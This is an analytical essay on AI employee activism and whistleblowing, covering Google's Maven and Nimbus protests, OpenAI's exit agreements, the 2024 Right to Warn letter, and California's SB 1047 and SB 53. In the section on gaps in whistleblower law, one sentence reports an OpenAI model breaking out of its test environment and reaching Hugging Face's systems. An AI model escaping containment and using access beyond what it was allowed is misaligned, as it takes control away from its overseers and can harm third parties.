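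The job market can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies were already punishing activists when it was strong. Two organisers of a 2018 walkout at Google over sexual harassment said the company had retaliated against them, and in 2020 Amazon dismissed two employees who had criticised its warehouse conditions and climate record. Some campaigns were also failing. In 2019 hundreds of employees of GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, asked it to drop a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

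Boag and colleagues think that companies learned from the early campaigns. In 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1–3% of a workforce could sometimes win by creating bad publicity (the Maven letter had somewhat more support). Managers later found that they could wait out the hostile press coverage until the campaign faded. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, adds that companies have put clauses in contracts to prevent cancellation under pressure from staff.

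Nimbus was also much harder to stop than Maven. Even half of $1.2 billion is more than 60 times the value of the Maven contract. Google was mostly selling cloud services it already offered, so it probably did not depend on a few engineers agreeing to build something new. The protesters were also easier to dismiss. Google could not sensibly have dismissed the 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter, but 50 people were well under 0.1% of its workforce, and an employer can more easily justify dismissing people for occupying an office than for signing a letter.

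The Nimbus case shows that an employer will dismiss a small, replaceable group of workers over a contract it values. It does not show that AI researchers had lost their leverage by 2024. Berger was writing about tech workers in general, and the few people who can train a frontier model may have been in a stronger position than ever.

### Counting campaigns

Maven and Nimbus are famous, so they are poor guides to how such campaigns usually end. Belfield relied on well-known cases like these. He reviewed activism from 2013 to 2019 in three areas (autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and organising inside companies), described his examples as illustrative, and compared them with general theories of when experts persuade governments and when workers persuade managers. This is a reasonable way to find possible causes of success, such as scarce talent and a shared professional culture, but it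 cannot show how often campaigns fail when those causes are present.

Researchers and labour organisers maintain the much broader Collective Action in Tech archive, which held 506 actions when Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) listed it. The archive's creators searched news databases for articles in which words such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of terms such as "employee", and added some cases from public contributions. An action qualifies if at least two workers took part and presented a cause of wider public interest to people outside their own group.

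Nedzhvetskaya and Tan used the archive to study AI. Of more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, 25 directly involved AI, and ten of those were protests against specific corporate contracts. The other 15 included complaints from low-paid data labelers and strikes by delivery drivers whose work an algorithm controlled. The list shows little cooperation between rival companies' staff, which a joint employee statement requires. Most of the 25 actions involved one company or a group of academics, and the clearest exception is the series of strikes by Chinese delivery drivers. None of the 25 groups asked a government to pass a law, although some British Uber drivers went to court in the Netherlands.

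Boag and colleagues sorted the archive's entries on ethical issues up to 2021 into 150 separate actions. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes, none of which involved a majority of a company's staff. The researchers conclude that letters have lost force because employers know that further action is unlikely to follow. The cases they discuss fit that conclusion, but they did not compare the success rates of letters and strikes, and they examined in detail only three campaigns, all of which they considered successful.

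In a newer count, Abdalla searched US newspapers for articles about employees of Google and Microsoft up to March 2025. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions, internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28%, while protests over war or in support of Palestinians made up 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

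The decline seems to contradict the archive. Anway reported that its maintainers found that more than 80% of the past decade's actions had taken place since 2019. They recorded one action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Both trends could be real, because Abdalla covers two companies and includes individuals who acted alone, while the archive covers the whole industry, including warehouse and delivery workers, and excludes people who acted alone.

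All these figures depend on press reports, which may miss petitions that management quietly grants or that everybody ignores. Abdalla acknowledges that editors may have lost interest after 2020. The archive relies on searches in English only, and 58% of its actions through 2020 took place at seven American companies. It lists individual actions without recording how each contributed to a campaign's result. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such data, so the common view that staff win less often than they used to still depends mainly on a few prominent cases.

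In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compared cases from 2008 to 2023 in which AI had harmed workers, to identify the circumstances in which the harm was or was not addressed. Workers with expertise or a strong position in the labour market were more likely to get a remedy. This supports Belfield's emphasis on bargaining power with a broader set of cases, though workers who complain of harm to themselves may fare differently from those who object to a military customer.

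Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that activism on social issues made activism over pay and conditions more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They suggest that protest builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. Mazo told Tech Policy Press that most workers who protested on social issues were ignored or faced retaliation, and concluded that their bosses did not share their goals. Some companies may instead have more restless staff, which would produce both kinds of activism. But if the authors' explanation is right, a company that defeats a campaign over a contract may face a union drive the following year.

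### Refusing work and asking for a law

Belfield's appendix offers a useful way to compare these campaigns with later ones. It treats the government, company managers and employees as three "veto players" in military AI, a political science term for people or groups whose agreement is needed for a change. If the government wants a new system and managers want to sell it, staff can still block it by refusing to build it.

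Google's staff could veto Google's participation in Project Maven, but they could not stop the project as long as another company's staff were willing to do the work. Employees of rival companies could block a government project by refusing together, as the Never Again signers tried to do and as Google and OpenAI staff tried again with their letter of February 2026. They would need to include staff at every capable supplier, and some suppliers, such as Palantir, attract people who are comfortable with military work.

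Employees who ask for a new law on AI have less leverage than those who oppose a contract, because they want a change that other people can block. An employer that fears losing them can endorse the proposal, lobby for it or stop lobbying against it, but only legislators can pass it, and legislators lose nothing directly if an engineer resigns. Employees therefore have to rely much more on persuading outsiders that they know something important.

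Staff also wait longer for an answer from a legislature than from their employer. Google announced its decision on Maven within three months of the first news reports, while a legislature can take years, amend a proposal heavily, or pass it for reasons unrelated to the staff. But a law is harder to undo than a company's promise. Google's managers ended their weapons promise by editing a web page, while Congress would have had to pass another act to return atomic energy to military control after 1946.

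## The 2024 Right to Warn letter and the protection of staff who speak

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Unlike the Google employees who had opposed the Project Maven contract, the signers wanted protection for objecting at all. They wanted it because OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between criticising the company and keeping their shares, a practice it gave up shortly before the letter appeared. Since then, California and the European Union have given some AI staff legal protection, and a broader US bill is pending in Congress.

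### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause and to keep the agreement's existence secret. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested. The secrecy made the clause more effective, since current staff could not tell whether former colleagues had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

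Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. The news site Vox revealed the terms in mid-May. In the same week, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they together ran the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

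Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause bound both sides. Five days later it announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported.

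The letter of 4 June cannot have caused the release, which came 12 days earlier. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage. Former staff deserve part of the credit, because the coverage depended on people like Kokotajlo who were willing to risk their money. Current employees presumably mattered too, since they would one day have faced the same agreement.

### The argument and the four requests

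Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with the risks of AI, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. In the footnotes, they quoted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US and British governments acknowledging these risks, but they didn't try to prove that the risks were real. The companies could hardly dismiss the signers as alarmists for repeating what the companies had said themselves. OpenAI, for example, had promised to operate "as if these risks are existential".

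The Right to Warn letter argues that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. It says they have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and a financial interest in avoiding oversight. The signers did not think that special forms of corporate governance could correct this. They reasoned that as long as governments lack effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the company that might be at fault.

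The signers asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and will not punish critics by obstructing their vested financial benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
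4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's wording on vested benefits went further than OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could sell them mainly in sales the company organised. Excluding a critic from those sales would have obstructed the benefit without cancelling the equity.

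The signers asked for voluntary commitments from companies that they said could not all be relied on to share information voluntarily, which is somewhat inconsistent. The requests still made sense as a first step because a company could grant them immediately, without new legislation. A written release from a contract term is also harder to withdraw than a policy like Google's promise on weapons, since a former employee could rely on the release in court. A promise to support a "culture of open criticism" is much harder to enforce than such a release.

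None of the four requests would require a company to make its models safer. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, said in TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* that requirements such as safety testing were still missing everywhere.

### Protecting confidential information

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. An employee who published details of a model's weaknesses might help a rival, a foreign intelligence service or someone who wanted to misuse the model. Employees may also not know all the relevant facts, and their colleagues may stop writing down doubts if they expect them to appear in the press.

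This objection has little force against the request to end non-disparagement agreements, because people can criticise a company without revealing secrets. It is a serious objection to letting staff publish confidential information. In response, the signers accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. But they said staff should remain free to go to the public until their company provides one. A company that fears leaks would therefore have a reason to set up the process.

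The signers did not say who should decide whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company and its critics will often disagree about that, and they may even disagree about what is confidential. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking. He said he had sent a safety document to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. An independent body with access to the document could have settled the question, which is a good argument for the signers' request that staff be able to take concerns to one.

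### Who signed, and why most had left

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The letter barely qualifies as a joint employee statement, since only five of its signers still worked at the two companies and four of those five were anonymous. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had previously worked at Anthropic, which had no other connection with the signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter but were not employed by either company.

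Eight of the 13 signers had already left their companies. They could no longer lose those jobs, and since 23 May those who had worked at OpenAI also had its assurance that their vested equity was safe. Current employees risked their salaries and unvested equity. The exit agreements were a particular problem for people who left, and some of the people most worried about OpenAI had resigned because of their concerns.

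The four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter were equivalent to about 0.5% of the company's workforce in November 2023, and the workforce had grown since then. Nearly all employees had signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but signers of the June 2024 letter stood to gain no comparable financial reward.

Former staff can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left in February could describe how OpenAI treated safety work until then, but not the model it began training in May.

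### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It did not accept or reject the four principles. The hotline provided part of the anonymous process the signers wanted, but they had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation. Google DeepMind made no public comment, TIME reported.

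Later in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer to what the letter had asked for. Anthropic admitted in July that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them. In October its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, ruled out such terms where they could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. That same month, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. The letter probably encouraged these steps, but the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements would have been reason enough for them.

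In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to rewards for reporting wrongdoing. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

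The complainants had to present a dispute about AI safety as one about securities law, because securities law had a rule that OpenAI might have broken. The rule would protect a researcher who told the SEC that OpenAI was misleading investors, but not necessarily one who warned another agency about a dangerous model.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law left a gap

The United States has no general whistleblower law. Congress has mostly protected private-sector workers one field at a time, often after a disaster. The accounting fraud at the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. These laws generally protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York is an exception.

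This is a poor fit for AI, where a company could, without breaking any law, train a model that helps people make biological weapons. An employee who reported the danger would have nothing illegal to point to. Government employees have broader protection, because the federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers them when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Courts have not read that phrase to require an imminent catastrophe.

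During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

### How far new laws have closed it

Three measures deal with the gap directly. They differ in whom they protect and, most of all, in whether they protect staff who speak publicly.

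| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, and contractors |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let others obtain advanced AI | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
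| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act | The employer and the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Pending in Congress | In force for the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers to retaliate against these employees or use contracts to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. This is the closest any US law has come to the process the 2024 signers wanted.

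But few people qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and finds a danger may fall outside the clause because managing risk is not part of the job. The definition also does not mention former employees, who made up most of the signers in 2024. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

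SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and an eligible employee can report that without showing that a catastrophe is likely. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for the clause, though the protection is narrow.

A federal law could still displace SB 53. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have pre-empted some state AI laws, including SB 53 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After criticism, the company said it would revise the pre-emption language. The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would also have replaced state laws on frontier safety (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its Democratic author has been reworking it to displace only state laws that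 are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Employees would lose SB 53's protections if Congress replaced the law without an equivalent clause.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the bill that comes closest to filling the gap. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI workers. The reportable violation would be the company's failure to respond appropriately to the danger, but employees would need only to reasonably believe that such a failure had occurred.

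An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The U.S. Senate bill's remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost pay with interest. The bill also adopts the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

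That rule could matter a great deal, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the bill, if she showed that her warnings were protected and had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its account.

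No contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from informing Congress. It might still stop them from talking to a journalist, because the bill protects only reports to officials and within the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign so that he could warn the public, and he would have faced the same choice under the bill. The bill also would not protect anyone for signing an open letter, an issue that became pressing when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

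In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the bill by pointing to AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreements, and the former staff who exposed them, therefore probably influenced the bill. The letter's contribution is harder to isolate, although the bill addresses the gap that the letter's signers had described a year earlier.

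Twenty-two groups backed the bill, but it stalled. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

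The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An employee must still report a breach to be protected, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can itself be a breach.

The directive also protects people who go public if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act within a set time, usually three months. This is close to the sequence that the 2024 signers proposed, and the courts decide whether the earlier steps have failed. But the directive probably offers little to a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco.

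New York may go further than California in practice. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents, which will widen the range of breaches staff can report.

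### Former staff and OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees publicly opposed management's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company's commercial arm. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing to stop the change. The former employees offered the court an amicus brief arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit them. Four of the twelve (Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had signed the Right to Warn letter. Under the old exit agreements, speaking out in this way could have cost former staff their equity.

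Later that month, about ten former employees joined Nobel laureates, law professors and others in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could use their powers over charities to challenge the plan. Less than two weeks later, on 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

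The final restructuring, in October 2025, gave the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created a week before the Right to Warn letter, became a committee of the nonprofit with the power to stop a model's release.

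The former employees probably helped bring this about, since they could describe how OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to attract staff. But both attorneys general had started asking questions in 2024, and charities and Musk were pressing them too. OpenAI also could not safely complete its plan if the attorneys general objected, and Congress and the courts rarely give that kind of legal power to anyone who agrees with AI staff. The attorneys general did not preserve the old limit on investors' profits, which OpenAI abolished in the same restructuring.

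## The 2024 employee letter for California's AI safety bill

On 9 September 2024, more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The Right to Warn letter, three months earlier, had asked AI companies for promises rather than legislation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same state senator.

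### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used roughly ten times as much computing power as any model then in existence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, test whether a model could cause "critical harm", and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

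Amendments over the summer softened the June version of the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that one amendment made clear that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public.

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security. It also argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Google warned that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its Llama models, said developers would stop releasing models this way if the law could hold them responsible for what others did with the models. It also complained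 of a mandate to meet "standards that don’t exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Meta's point about open models was the hardest to answer. The bill did not require developers to shut down copies outside their control, but before releasing a model, they would still have had to judge what strangers might do with a modified copy. If they judged wrongly, they could not have recalled the model.

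### The letter and its signers

By 9 September both houses had passed the bill, and nobody could amend it any more. The employees were appealing to Newsom alone, who had until the end of the month to approve or reject it.

Their short statement said that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. It called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

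The letter's claim that testing was feasible was probably its most useful part, since many people had already warned of the risks. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations it relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Employees of the companies that run such tests were well placed to say whether they could be done. But both claims can be true, because a company can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon even if experts have not agreed what result should count as a pass. A law that forbids "unreasonable risk" needs some way to decide what counts as a pass.

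Counts of the signers differ slightly. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, Axios gives about 120, and the bill's sponsors later claimed more than 120, perhaps because some people signed late. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, found that 37 signers worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some signers were anonymous, so the number may be higher.

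Tech.co wrote that more than a hundred workers had "gone up against their employers", but the Standard's figures support that description for only about a third of them. Many of the rest were former employees or worked for a company that did not oppose the bill. They included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and the head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed the bill.

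OpenAI's 15 signers were equivalent to about 2% of its staff in November 2023, and the company had grown since. Still, they were nearly four times as many as the current OpenAI employees who had signed the Right to Warn letter in June. Three signers came from Meta, a far larger company whose business model the bill threatened most directly. Meta's staff may have agreed with management about open models, or they may have been less willing to disagree publicly.

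### Contradicting an employer on a live bill

Google's staff had asked their own management to drop Project Maven, and management could weigh the request in private against the value of the contract. The 37 employees who signed the September 2024 letter appealed to Governor Newsom instead of their employers. OpenAI had sent Newsom a copy of its letter opposing the bill on 21 August, and less than three weeks later 15 of its employees gave him the opposite advice.

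A company that lobbies on a technical bill relies on officials trusting its expertise. Employees who publicly disagree show those officials that people with the same knowledge can reach a different conclusion, and that the company's position may partly reflect its commercial interests. The employees could also speak for themselves about OpenAI's prediction that engineers would leave California. Fifteen people who wanted the bill to become law were presumably not planning to leave because of it. But they were too few to show what their colleagues would do, and OpenAI's warning also covered companies and entrepreneurs.

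Two former OpenAI employees had already attacked the company's position in much stronger terms. On 23 August, while the bill was still before the legislature, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, told Newsom and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying. They answered its arguments in turn:

- Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation, and if it ever did, a federal law could displace California's.
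- OpenAI had made the same threat to leave over the EU's AI Act and had not left. The bill would also apply to anyone doing business in California, so moving away would not avoid it.
- OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

The first argument has held up well, since Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The last is weaker than it looks, because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces embarrassment, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue it for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model. OpenAI could have supported the practices and opposed the liability without contradicting itself, but its letter hardly discussed liability.

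Saunders and Kokotajlo also made specific accusations, including that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by deploying GPT-4 in India. Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft had given an early version to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. OpenAI strongly disputed the pair's description of its position on the bill and repeated that safety rules for frontier AI should be federal, according to *Disappointed but not surprised*.

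The September letter did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or disclose anything, which made it easier for current employees to sign and for their employers to ignore.

### The other pressures on Newsom

The employees were a small part of a large campaign over the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), as did eight trade and policy groups in a joint letter (NetChoice, 2024). The groups objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that the liability risk would stop developers from releasing large open models. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter circulated by the investor Y Combinator, claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

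Opposition from Newsom's own party probably mattered more. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill. Their opposition let Newsom reject a safety bill without siding only with business. *Astral Codex Ten's SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters of the bill, instead emphasises wealthy technology investors, including Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom. The post is openly partisan and does not show that any donor changed the governor's mind.

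The bill had wide support. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists as supporters several large unions, more than 70 academics and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. It also reports that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had negotiated. Actors such as Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda signed a separate letter on 24 September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024) also mentioned the AI employees.

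In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". The company did not fully endorse the bill. Even so, its letter may have been stronger evidence than the employees' letter that the bill was workable, because Anthropic would have had to pay to comply.

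### The reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons in his veto message. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Third, California needed a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities are developing.

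In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not mention the employees. But he accepted much of what they had said, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument for a veto, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress failed to act.

Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and its first two reasons do conflict in that way. The first has some merit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The second misses the point of the bill, which was meant to address dangers such as help with biological weapons. A general chatbot could give that help in an ordinary conversation, outside any high-risk setting.

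SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, also casts doubt on the first two reasons. It too covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its duties do not depend on where people use the models. If these features had decided the 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The cost to developers and the strength of the opposition probably mattered more. In May 2024, well before any employee wrote to him, Newsom warned at a symposium that over-regulating could put California in a "perilous position".

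### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help develop new safeguards. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and startup founder who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and found that the evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since the March draft, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

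Wiener based SB 53 on the report. In the first sentence of a coalition letter supporting the bill, Encode (2025), one of its sponsors, reminded Newsom that it followed his own working group's recommendations. In July 2025 Wiener asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views. Most companies stayed neutral and Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to the newsletter Project Liberty. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

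The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares SB 53 with SB 1047, using the committee's June 2024 description of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (June 2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same computing threshold, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
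| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risk |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Not compulsory |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations | $1 million |
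| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, if the state funds it |

Whistleblower protection also survived, in a narrower form. The largest loss was the standard for safety plans. Under SB 53, the state can punish a large developer for breaking its own plan, but not for writing a weak one. The employees had said that testing for severe harms and adopting reasonable safeguards were feasible and appropriate. SB 53 falls well short of what they supported, since it only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they do these things.

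SB 53 removed much of the conflict between the companies and the employees who had contradicted them. Developers had already promised to publish safety plans, and the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by their models. Most of the companies had little reason to oppose it once Wiener dropped the provisions that could have cost them the most.

### Evidence that staff influenced the laws

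No direct evidence links the September letter to SB 53. Newsom's veto message does not mention it, and the committee's 2025 summary of the bill's supporters lists civil society, labour and AI safety groups and Anthropic, but no group of employees. The letter, the actors, the unions and the polls may all have helped to keep attention on the issue, but the expert report and the removal of liability are enough to explain the change between 2024 and 2025.

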